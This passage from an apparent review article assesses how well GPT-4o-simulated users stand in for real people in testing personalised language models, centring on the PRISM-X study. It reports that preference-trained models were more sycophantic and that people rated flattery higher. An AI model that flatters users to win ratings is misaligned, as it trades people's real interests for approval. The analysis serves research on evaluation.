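Human studies like these are rare, partly because people must read each new response. The reward model inside a personalisation method is easier to test, because it only has to predict which of two existing responses a person preferred. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *LoRe*, whose method, like PReF, gives each user a weighted mix of shared reward functions. Researchers can check that mix against a dataset's held-out human choices. Developers usually rely on a language model to judge the new responses that a model then writes, and Bose and colleagues warn that such judges favour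 common tastes over those of minorities.

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO's predictions on real choices from PRISM and included a pooled baseline, so readers can compare FSPO's advantage on synthetic preferences with its advantage on real ones.

| Preferences | Measure | Pooled model | FSPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Roleplay users | Win rate over the generic model | 72.4% | 82.6% | 10 points |
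| Real PRISM participants | Choices predicted correctly | 61.7% | 82.8% | 21 points |

The two rows measure different things, so the doubled figure for real preferences doesn't show that the advantage is larger there. Predicting a choice between two existing responses is also easier than writing a response that someone will prefer. For instance, a model can learn that a person always picks the longer answer without being able to write a good long answer.

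The 82.8 per cent is surprisingly high for PRISM. In Dong and colleagues' test on that dataset, GPT-4 was right 72.7 per cent of the time, even with a participant's full profile. One possible explanation is that the examples in the prompt overlapped with the test. Four rated responses to one opening message can form six pairs. If the prompt shows that someone preferred A to B and B to C, a model can predict that they preferred A to C without knowing anything about their taste. The paper describes the test only briefly and does not specify whether pairs from one conversation could appear in both the examples and the test.

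The same problem affects *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), which also used real PRISM choices. *EXACT* describes tastes with 42 attributes, such as "concise" and "empathetic". For each past choice, it finds three attributes that, when added to the prompt, make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. When the user asks something new, it finds the most similar earlier prompt and reuses its attributes.

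On three open models, EXACT predicted 65.9 to 66.6 per cent of PRISM choices, compared with 54.8 to 59.3 per cent when the same models were given only the user's history. But Yu and colleagues split each person's pairs at random and note that PRISM prompts can recur with different responses, so the most similar earlier prompt may have been identical to the test prompt. Each sample also had only 10 people with about four test choices each. With about 40 choices per sample, accuracy should vary by about 7 points between samples by chance, but the reported standard deviations for EXACT are all below 1 point, which is hard to explain.

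EXACT shows that one person's preferences can change with the question. In one of its examples, a user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. PReF's Attributes users are assigned preferences, such as a taste for concise and formal answers, that stay the same on every topic. Testing on such users favours methods that fit a single profile to each person. Drift, one such method, improved on the history-only baseline by only 1.3 to 2.0 points with real PRISM choices.

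In PReF's second set of simulated users, GPT-4o played PRISM's participants. After ten choices, PReF's responses beat a non-personalised response 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for responses based on instructions the participants had written for an AI model. The real participants might not have preferred PReF's responses to those based on their own instructions.

### When the responses are too similar to reveal a preference

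Real choices can also make personalisation look less useful than it is. If everyone chooses among similar responses, their choices will show little about what different people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, nobody can choose one that affirms their faith.

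The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw, in a local language, 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help and travel advice, and chose among four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary response of Llama 3.3 70B. The main analysis used two dimensions that political scientists have found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular and rational values, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

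Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to classify the values in each answer. People's scores centred on the balanced position and spread in all directions. Almost all the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people were at least as secular and self-expressive as the least secular and least self-expressive models.

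Some of the spread in people's positions is probably due to chance. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's position is based on roughly 14 choices, or seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three written responses would often end up far from the centre. The models' scores are steadier because they are averages over all the prompts. But chance cannot explain why the models leaned so consistently in one direction.

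Making a model's wording more random did not reliably make its values more varied. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four responses sampled from one model contained a traditional response, and 30 per cent contained one that favoured survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

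Suppose 30 per cent of users want a traditional response and always choose one when they can. If 15 per cent of the response sets contain one, only 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5 per cent of recorded choices reveal this preference. If 60 per cent do, 18 per cent of choices reveal it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in training. Standard methods struggled to learn any of the four values from PRISM's responses, even though these came from 21 models, but learned all four better from a single model's deliberately varied responses. A small gain from personalisation on PRISM may therefore mean that its responses were too alike rather than that its participants wanted the same thing.

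The team used varied responses to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. For 44 per cent of the comparisons, people also explained their choice in writing. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so researchers can directly measure how often people disagree about the same options. Developers can therefore learn the reward functions of a method like PReF from people instead of GPT-4o's role-play, at least for the subjects and countries the dataset covers.

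### Labels that people checked but did not choose

*Personalized RewardBench* takes its 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred response to cover those points and a rejected one to avoid them. In one example, a user with a problem at work needed advice on talking to a supervisor. The preferred response gave that advice, while the rejected one discussed only technical matters.

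Five annotators then scored the responses from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote those they found unsatisfactory. The preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. This confirms that the responses follow their instructions, but none of the users who asked the questions chose between the two answers. The rejected responses also scored lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 to 5.0, so the pairs differ in more than personal fit.

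Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the main test, picked the preferred response 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. A model can therefore score fairly well by recognising what makes an answer generally good, although Gemini may have had an advantage in telling the two responses apart because it also wrote them. When it received the list of the user's points, its accuracy rose to 98 or 99 per cent. This means the benchmark can measure personalisation mainly between about 75 and 98 per cent accuracy.

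The paper also trained four personalisation methods and a standard reward model on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots. It adapted the personalisation methods to use a written profile because the benchmark has only one question per user. The table shows accuracy averaged over three subject areas. In these results, only the personalisation methods used a profile.

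| | Built on Llama 3.2 3B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 70.4% | 59.2% |
| SynthesizeMe | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 52.7% | 55.3% |

With the smaller Llama model, the standard reward model beat every personalisation method and VPL came fourth, but with the larger one, VPL came first and the standard model fourth. Someone using this benchmark to choose between the two methods would reach opposite conclusions depending on which version of Llama they used. The standard model is the closest thing here to a pooled baseline, though the paper's appendix suggests it may have received some information about the user.

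The paper argues that its benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. It tests this by using six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small chatbot, and to train that chatbot further. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models correlated with the quality of the results at 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for a rival benchmark based on PRISM. But with six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results cannot show which benchmark is better. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the paper's benchmark, a small version of InternLM2, produced the second-best results in both tests.

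A language model judged the final responses using the same lists of points that had determined the benchmark's labels, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that the benchmark predicts what people like.

### Good enough for training, but not for testing

The human studies support training on simulated users more strongly than testing on them. Both FSPO and PReF learned from synthetic preferences how tastes vary, and both produced responses that people preferred to a generic model's. A pooled model might have done as well, but the synthetic training data would still have been useful.

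Training can tolerate some kinds of error in simulated preferences because real people's choices correct them later. Suppose half of the simulated users like formal answers, but only a tenth of real people do. PReF can still learn a function that measures formality, and a real person's 15 choices then determine how much weight it gets. If the same simulated users were used to test models, a model that wrote formally to everyone would satisfy half of them but only a tenth of real people. Training suffers more when the simulation leaves out a difference between people. PReF cannot adapt to a person's taste for religious language, for example, if none of its functions measures that kind of language.

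The simulations correctly predicted that FSPO and PReF would beat a generic model, but they overstated the margin. Because the two methods had nearly equal scores, they provide little evidence about whether synthetic tests can rank methods. FSPO's study offers a weak hint that they may not. On simulated users, an imitation-trained model that saw the user's choices beat the generic model 62.8 per cent of the time. With real users, FSPO beat an imitation-trained model by more than it beat the generic one, which suggests that the generic model was the better of the two. However, the difference was only 4 points, and the imitation-trained model may not have been the same in both tests.

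Synthetic tests also give conflicting results. VPL nearly matched PReF on the Attributes users, winning 80 per cent of comparisons with the original model after ten choices, but it did worse than a pooled model on FSPO's Roleplay users. The research teams implemented VPL differently, so the conflict may come from their implementations as well as their simulated users. Finding out which ranking is right would require real people to compare several methods, including a pooled model, as participants in PRISM-X did. Kirk and colleagues found in that study that adapting to individuals brought only "marginal gains" over pooled training.

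## PRISM-X: the same experiment with 530 people and their simulated counterparts

In PRISM-X (Kirk et al., May 2026), real users compared a personalised model with a pooled model trained on the same preferences. The human studies of FSPO and PReF did not include this comparison. Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a simulated version of each participant, so we can see how much real users gained from personalisation and whether simulated users would have given the same answer.

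### Four models compared blind

In September 2025, PRISM-X brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM in late 2023. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each participant compared four versions of Meta's Llama.

| Model | Training on PRISM preferences | What it receives about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | Nothing |
| Pooled | DPO on everyone's preferences | Nothing |
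| Personalised | P-DPO on everyone's preferences, labelled by person | Numbers learned from that person's ratings |
| Prompted | None | A written description of the person |

The first three models were based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prompted model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its description of the person contained either basic demographics or a longer profile that GPT-4o had written from their survey answers and past conversations. The team assigned these variants at random, found little difference between them in most analyses and usually combined them.

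Each participant completed four rounds, three on PRISM's themes (a free topic, values and controversy) and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw the four replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models had neutral labels, appeared in random order and were told to keep replies to around 50 words. Sessions took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour, which comes to about £5,500 for all participants.

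The personalised model relied on preferences that were almost two years old, but this seems to have been a minor problem. 92 per cent of participants agreed that their 2023 statement of how an AI should behave still represented them. Their habits had changed much more, with daily use of language models rising from 5 to 32 per cent.

### How P-DPO learns one person's taste

P-DPO comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It is meant to stop the majority's preferences from overriding everyone else's, as they can in pooled training. It does this by giving the model a user embedding, a set of numbers that represents one person's tastes. The model receives the embedding in front of the prompt, as if it were ten extra tokens that don't correspond to any words. In PRISM-X, the embedding for user u is a weighted sum of ten shared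 components:

e_u = w_u1 v_1 + w_u2 v_2 + … + w_u10 v_10.

Training fits the components v, which are the same for everyone, and each person's weights w. PReF represents people similarly, but its shared components score responses, whereas the components v directly influence what the model writes.

P-DPO uses the quantity h from FSPO's training objective, which measures how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. It calculates h twice, once with the user's own embedding (h_u) and once with a generic embedding (h_0), and the loss combines the two:

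loss = −α log σ(βh_u) − (1 − α) log σ(βh_0).

The constant β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and α sets the balance between learning what an individual user likes and learning what users like in general. Kirk and colleagues set both to 0.5. The model has no ratings for new users, so it uses the generic embedding for them.

For example, suppose Ana prefers a plain answer and Ben prefers a warm one. The generic terms in their losses push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Their individual terms involve different embeddings, so the model can learn to write plainly for Ana and warmly for Ben. If both prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, all the terms push the model in the same direction and it learns to be accurate for everyone. Pooled DPO has only the generic terms, so it can learn the shared preference for accuracy but not the difference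 in style that Ana and Ben prefer.

### What the participants preferred

Participants preferred both trained models to the generic one, and the generic one to the prompted one. The table shows ratings and prices relative to the generic model.

| Model | Favourite opening reply | Rating out of 100 | Price per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
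| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The personalised model's rating was only 1.46 points above the pooled model's, so three quarters of its advantage over the generic model came from training on preferences pooled across users. Comparing the personalised model only with the generic one, as FSPO's and PReF's human studies essentially did, would have made the gain from personalisation look about four times as large as it was.

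Even the 1.46 points are uncertain. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in favourite opening replies was not quite significant. When participants ranked the models after the full conversation, the personalised model beat the pooled one in an estimated 51 per cent of pairings (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 53).

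Technical faults add to the uncertainty. About 6.7 per cent of conversations included an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. The 1.46-point gap is adjusted for these errors. Without adjustment it would be 4.0 points, mostly because participants penalised the pooled model for its failures. Excluding the affected conversations reduces the gap to 0.9 points, and excluding every participant who saw an error reduces it to 0.4.

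#### Longer and more flattering replies

Some of the trained models' advantage came from writing more. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would pick a reply by 57 per cent. At that rate, the 49-character gap between the trained and generic models would raise the odds by about 25 per cent, while the pooled model's odds were 31 per cent higher than the generic model's.

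Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the pooled model's advantage in opening choices almost disappeared, with odds only 2 per cent above the generic model's. The personalised model's odds remained 14 per cent higher, which is some evidence that it had learned individual tastes. The final rankings don't support this, because both trained models had the same 19 per cent advantage after the adjustment. The gap between their ratings also halved, to about 0.7 points. However, adjusting for length may remove a real benefit, since a longer reply can contain more useful information.

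The trained models were also more flattering. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models averaged 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting as a companion instead of a tool), and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even when the replies were equally long.

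A one-point increase in sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the trained models' extra half point of sycophancy corresponds to about 1.1 rating points, nearly as large as the whole gain from personalisation. This is only a correlation, but it raises a problem for any benchmark that aims to reproduce human ratings. People may rate flattery highly in a two-minute conversation even if it would not serve them well over months of use, and an accurate simulation would reproduce those high ratings.

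#### Why personalisation added so little

One explanation is that the pooled model was already partly personalised, because PRISM's participants chose their own topics and a question can contain clues about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may have happened if participants returned to the topics they had discussed in 2023.

P-DPO may also have had too little to learn from, since PRISM contains an average of only 46 ratings per person, or people may want much the same things from short replies. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show that personalisation in general adds little. The prompted model's poor result is also hard to generalise. It mostly reflects the model's short replies, since its disadvantage in choices and rankings vanished after the adjustment for length. A stronger model might also make better use of a written profile.

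### Replacing each participant with GPT-4o

For the simulation, GPT-4o played each participant under three conditions, using the demographics, description of personal values and statement about AI behaviour that the person had given for PRISM. In the first, it read the real participant's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the second, it held its own conversations with all four models on the assigned theme and then ranked them. The third was the same as the second, except that GPT-4o began with the real participant's opening message.

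GPT-4o did not see the participants' past ratings, which P-DPO had learned from. If someone's ratings showed a taste for dry humour that their profile didn't mention, the personalised model might have learned to use it, but GPT-4o had no basis for simulating that preference. The simulation could therefore miss the kind of benefit that P-DPO is meant to provide.

To compare the overall results, the team used the Plackett–Luce model, which turns a set of rankings into a strength for each method. The probability that a user ranks method j first is

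λ_j / (λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3 + λ_4),

where λ_j is the strength of method j. If the strengths add up to 1, each is simply the probability that its method comes first. Among people, the estimates were 0.31 for the personalised model, 0.30 for the pooled model, 0.22 for the generic model and 0.17 for the prompted one.

| Simulated user's task | Correlation with human strengths | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|
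| Rank the participant's conversations | 0.99 | Pooled, personalised, generic, prompted |
| Hold its own conversations | 0.98 | Personalised, pooled, generic, prompted (as among people) |
| Hold its own, from the participant's opening message | 0.95 | Personalised, pooled, prompted, generic |

These almost perfect correlations are a poor measure of the gain from personalisation, because they depend mainly on the gap between the two trained models and the other two. Suppose a simulation gave strengths of 0.30 for the personalised model and 0.31 for the pooled one, and got the other two exactly right. Personalisation would appear to do harm, yet the correlation with the human strengths would still be 0.99. In the first condition, the typical error in a strength was 0.010, about the same as the difference between the personalised and pooled models.

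Reversing the top two is a minor mistake, since people barely distinguished them either. The third condition's mistake is more worrying because people more clearly preferred the generic model to the prompted one, choosing it in 57 per cent of pairings. GPT-4o also recovered the order less well when it started from the participant's real message, which is odd and suggests that the second condition's perfect order may be partly luck.

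Both trained models ranked above the other two in all three conditions. A developer could have learned from this that training on PRISM was worthwhile, but not whether to train a personalised model or a pooled one.

### How well each simulated user matched its person

Kirk and colleagues measured individual fidelity with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

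τ = (C − D) / 6.

Suppose a participant ranks the models, from best to worst, as personalised, pooled, generic, prompted, and the simulated participant ranks them personalised, generic, prompted, pooled. Both rank the personalised model above the other three and the generic model above the prompted one. They disagree on the other two pairs, pooled versus generic and pooled versus prompted. So C is 4, D is 2 and τ is 0.33. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and random rankings average 0.

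To measure human self-consistency, the team checked whether each participant's ratings put the models in the same order as their ranking from the same round. The simulated results cover 1,855 rounds without technical errors, from 497 participants.

| | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
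| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

Simulated users that read the participant's own conversations closed about a third of the gap between chance and human self-consistency in identifying the favourite, while those that held their own conversations closed only about a sixth. Starting from the participant's real opening message made little difference. τ was about 0.1, and the simulated users identified the right favourite about 32 per cent of the time.

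A harder comparison is with a program that predicts the overall human ranking for every person. Based on how often people preferred each model in each pairing, this program would have an average τ of about 0.18 and would identify the favourite about a third of the time. That is better than the simulated users that held their own conversations, and nearly as good as those that read the real ones. GPT-4o's profiles of 497 people therefore added little or nothing to what a single ranking for everyone would have predicted. The program isn't a practical alternative, however, because a benchmark's builder would not know the overall human ranking in advance.

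The self-consistency figure also sets the ceiling somewhat high, because participants gave the two judgements within minutes of each other, about the same conversations. If they had been asked again two weeks later, they would probably have agreed with themselves less, and the simulated users would have looked slightly better by comparison.

### Why the overall order survived

Simulated users could misjudge individuals and still put the models in roughly the right order because they shared some general tastes with people. Both groups favoured long, specific and sycophantic replies to a similar degree, and the trained models wrote more such replies. Errors about individuals largely averaged out over 1,855 rounds, but the shared tastes still affected the ranking.

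This would not help a benchmark compare two methods whose replies were equally long, specific and flattering and differed only in how well they suited each user. The personalised and pooled models are close to that case. Their opening replies had the same average length, and any advantage of the personalised model had to come mainly from fitting the individual, where the simulated users were weakest. PRISM-X therefore supports using simulated users to find large differences that most people care about. It gives much less reason to trust them to measure the gain from personalisation, which is the purpose of many such benchmarks.

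Running more simulations does not solve this. A test needs roughly 9,600 independent comparisons to distinguish a 51 per cent win rate from 50 per cent, far more than PRISM-X's 2,000 or so rounds. That many comparisons are easy to run with simulated users, but a larger sample reduces only random error, not a consistent bias towards one model's style.

### Favouring whatever comes first

The models were listed in random order, so each position should have received about a quarter of the favourites. Among people, the shares ranged from 23.2 to 28.6 per cent, with a slight preference for the last position, while GPT-4o chose the first position much more often than the others.

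| | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulated users, participant's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated users, own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

When simulated users held their own conversations, the model listed first was six times as likely to win as the model listed last, even though the prompt told GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking. Random ordering prevents this bias from favouring any method overall, but the bias still makes individual judgements less accurate. If a benchmark always listed the new method first and the old one last, position alone could give the new method an overwhelming win.

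*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already found this bias in most language-model judges, which favoured the first answer they read. PRISM-X's simulation may have made the bias worse by having GPT-4o rank four whole conversations at once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that, among list-based methods, asking a judge directly for a ranked list produced the most position bias, and adding an intermediate step before the final list produced the least.

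### Different topics and different conversations

Simulated users also chose different topics from real participants. They kept returning to familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK in any number, perhaps because developers train models to be careful with such subjects. Real participants also discussed news too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data, including the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

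To measure variety, the team converted each user's messages into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts are close together, then measured the distance between every pair of users. Simulated users were much closer together than real ones. The difference between the two sets of distances was above 0.90 for every theme, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied the most.

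A model may handle questions about remote work well and questions about abortion badly, so a benchmark whose simulated users write the questions can miss the subjects on which people disagree most. The wording of questions also affects results. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the human part of PRISM-X, tested separately whether models disclose that they are AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. The institute concludes that narrow sets of synthetic questions give a misleading picture of how models behave with real users.

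GPT-4o also conversed differently from the people it was playing. GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal details and beliefs | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating phrases from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

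The models under test responded to this by giving simulated users replies that were 1.25 points more opinionated, 0.85 points more specific and 0.41 points more sycophantic than their replies to people. The change in sycophancy was nearly as large as the 0.50 points associated with preference training. Replacing people with simulated users therefore changed the models' behaviour as well as the judgements of it.

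Real and simulated users also differed in how their sycophancy related to the model's over several turns. Kirk and colleagues took the two trained models' longer conversations and predicted each side's sycophancy from the other side's latest message and its own previous one. When a real user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply was followed by a slightly more sycophantic message from the user. When a simulated user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was about 0.08 points less sycophantic.

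These effects are small for a single turn but have opposite signs. A developer using the simulation to check whether a model and its users increasingly flatter each other could conclude that the model corrects itself, when real conversations show the reverse.

### What four models and one simulator can establish

PRISM-X is the most direct test of simulated users in personalisation research, but it compares only four models, two of which were nearly tied. It shows that a simulation can recover a large difference between models and get a small one wrong, but four models are too few to estimate how large a difference must be for simulated users to detect it reliably. The models were also small, and the replies and conversations were short. Larger models might gain more from personalisation, which would make the effect easier to detect.

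The participants came from 52 countries, but about 42 per cent were born in the United Kingdom or the United States, and 63 per cent were White. Only 14 came from Asia, and 47 of the 49 from Africa were born in South Africa. The study therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o simulated people from Asia or most of Africa better or worse than it simulated Europeans and Americans.

PRISM-X used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and gave it written profiles, a method Kirk and colleagues describe as widely used but relatively naive. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer simulator. Research on related tasks suggests that some of the problems persist, but none of it tests the gain from personalisation.

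The closest study is *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. The simulator whose ranking of the agents best matched a reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users, either as a group or individually.

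Other simulators also show GPT-4o's tendency to please. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people in which the simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and seldom showed realistic frustration. As a result, the agents tested on them looked more successful than they were with people.

Predicting an individual's judgements also remains difficult. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared language models' ratings with those of the learners they were simulating. Without example evaluations, the rank correlation was around 0.1 for many models, and an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes did as well as much larger ones. Adding examples brought the ratings closer to the learners' on average, but many correlations stayed low.

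*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports a more encouraging figure. Its simulated students agreed with two of the paper's authors on 73 to 74 per cent of choices between tutoring answers, while the two authors agreed with each other on 69.6 per cent. But the authors were guessing what an invented student would prefer, as the participants in PERSONA's human check did, so the comparison included no real students' preferences.

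A more promising change is to give the simulator the information that GPT-4o lacked in PRISM-X. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) proposes showing the model examples of a person's earlier judgements, along with the person's reasons and data on how they used the interface. Researchers could test this with PRISM, which contains each participant's ratings from 2023. They could show those ratings to a newer model, have it rank the conversations from 2025, and compare its rankings with the ones Kirk and colleagues released. The model's training data would have to exclude the released rankings, because otherwise the model might recall them instead of predicting them.

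## How to check a synthetic benchmark against a human sample

A benchmark's builder can test simulated users by asking real people to judge some of the same responses. The builder first states the claim under test, because it determines which people to recruit and what to ask them. The builder then screens the simulation cheaply, collects human judgements, compares the simulation with simple predictors, tests each kind of accuracy separately and tries another simulator. The builder can also use the human judgements to correct the simulated scores.

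### State the claim and the population

A benchmark score can support several claims, and each needs different human evidence.

| Claim | What to measure among people | What counts against the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: method A is better than method B | Which method people prefer in each pair | People clearly prefer one method and simulated users prefer the other |
| Size of gain: people rate A ten points higher | The average difference between people's ratings of A and B | The simulated gain lies outside the confidence interval of the human one |
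| Effect on a group: A helps older users | The same difference among older people | The simulated gain for the group is further from the real one than the overall human gain is |

The claim also needs to specify the population it covers. *Whose Personae?* reviewed 63 persona experiments and found that 43 per cent targeted an undefined general population and only 35 per cent discussed representativeness. It found a similar problem with the setting. In 60 per cent of the experiments, the interaction was wholly constructed and unlike ordinary use. For example, some researchers pasted survey traits into a prompt in a form that real users would rarely write.

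The review's checklist has six headings. Researchers should state the task and where the system will be used (application), whom the personas represent (population) and how they made the personas (data source). They should ask whether the people and interactions resemble real ones (ecological validity) and release the code and the full set of personas (reproducibility). Generalisability covers comparisons with other methods and between social groups, as well as funding and limitations.

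This is a good guide to documentation, but a benchmark can do well on it and still be wrong about people. PERSONA, one of the 63 experiments, specifies a population, starts from census records and comes with public software, but its human check did not measure the preferences of people who fit the personas.

### Screen the simulation before recruiting anyone

Some faults show up without a large human sample. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two inexpensive tests. In the study, nine language models rated on a six-point scale how harmful 160 claims were to particular groups, while answering as a man, a woman or an average person.

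The first test checks whether the answers are logically consistent. If simulated men rate a claim 2 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the average person's rating cannot be 5. Neumann and colleagues tried four wordings of the average-person prompt on six of the models and four divisive topics, which makes 96 combinations. In only 12 did the average person's rating fall between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80 per cent of claims. A stricter version required one fixed mixture of men and women to explain all the averages within a topic, and 19 combinations passed.

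The other test compares group differences with what people who know the subject would expect. Men and women should agree about a claim such as "A circle is round", but not about many claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. In a small human sample, women rated the abortion claims about 1.8 points more harmful than men did. The gap was 2.1 to 3.4 points in three versions of GPT-3.5, and almost zero in GPT-4 and GPT-5-mini. The test can be too strict, since a gap of only 0.12 points on the obvious claims was enough for GPT-4.1 to fail. But GPT-4.1 also had a gap of only 0.4 points on the abortion claims, which is a serious error.

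Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. After Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, the model passed every test of group differences, but its score on the simpler consistency test fell from 44 to 19 per cent.

The builder of an alignment benchmark can test the simulation in two ways before comparing it with a human sample. First, if 40 per cent of simulated women and 60 per cent of simulated men prefer a response, the share among simulated users of unstated gender should fall between those figures. Second, when one response in a pair is plainly broken, every group should prefer the other. A simulation that fails these tests is not worth an expensive human study, though one that passes may still be wrong about people.

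### Collect human judgements of the same responses

People and simulated users should judge the same responses to the same prompts. If simulated users hold their own conversations, the builder should test that setup too, since PRISM-X found that it changes both the topics and the models' behaviour. Each person should judge every method, including a pooled model, so that the methods can be compared using ratings from the same person. This removes the noise caused by some people rating everything highly.

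Some pairs should appear again days later with the responses in reverse order, to measure human self-consistency. Entering one method twice under different names also helps, because neither copy should win. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues that used language models to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant among people. A simulation that finds a difference almost everywhere will detect most real gains, so the test needs some cases with no real difference.

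The human answers must also be new to the simulator, so that it cannot reproduce them from its training data. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely check for this. Similarly, a builder who tries 20 persona prompts and keeps the best one has fitted the prompt to the test. Hullman and colleagues point to a solution by Manning and Horton, who defined the full set of scenarios and drew a random sample, then chose their prompts on one part of the sample and measured accuracy on the other.

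### Compare with simple predictors and with people themselves

An accuracy of 70 per cent is hard to interpret unless we know how well a simpler method would do. The simplest baseline predicts that everyone will make the majority's choice. A better one forecasts each person's choice from how often other people chose each response. If 60 per cent of the others preferred response A, it gives that person a 60 per cent probability of preferring A.

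For a choice between two responses, one standard measure of a forecast's error is

error = (p − c)²,

where p is the forecast probability of choosing A, and c is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. When 60 per cent of people choose A, the baseline's average error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A simulated user that simply names a response and is right 70 per cent of the time has an average error of 0.30. It picks the right response more often than the baseline, but it is so confident when wrong that it makes a worse forecast. A fair comparison therefore reports both measures, and asks the simulator for a probability where possible.

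Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a version of this measure for longer scales in their study of Lithuanian employees. They tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for every point on the scale, against the answer frequencies of 163 other employees. All 14 predicted individuals' answers less accurately than those frequencies did, with errors 6 to 55 per cent larger. They also asked 31 text-generating models the same questions up to 20 times per person and treated the spread of each model's answers as a forecast. The errors were 41 to 104 per cent larger, although this part covered at most 30 people.

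A regression on the employees' profiles, which contained 11 facts such as age, education and position, reduced the error by only 1 per cent compared with the answer frequencies. The profiles therefore contained little information that any method could use. Without the regression as a baseline, someone might blame the language models for all of their poor performance.

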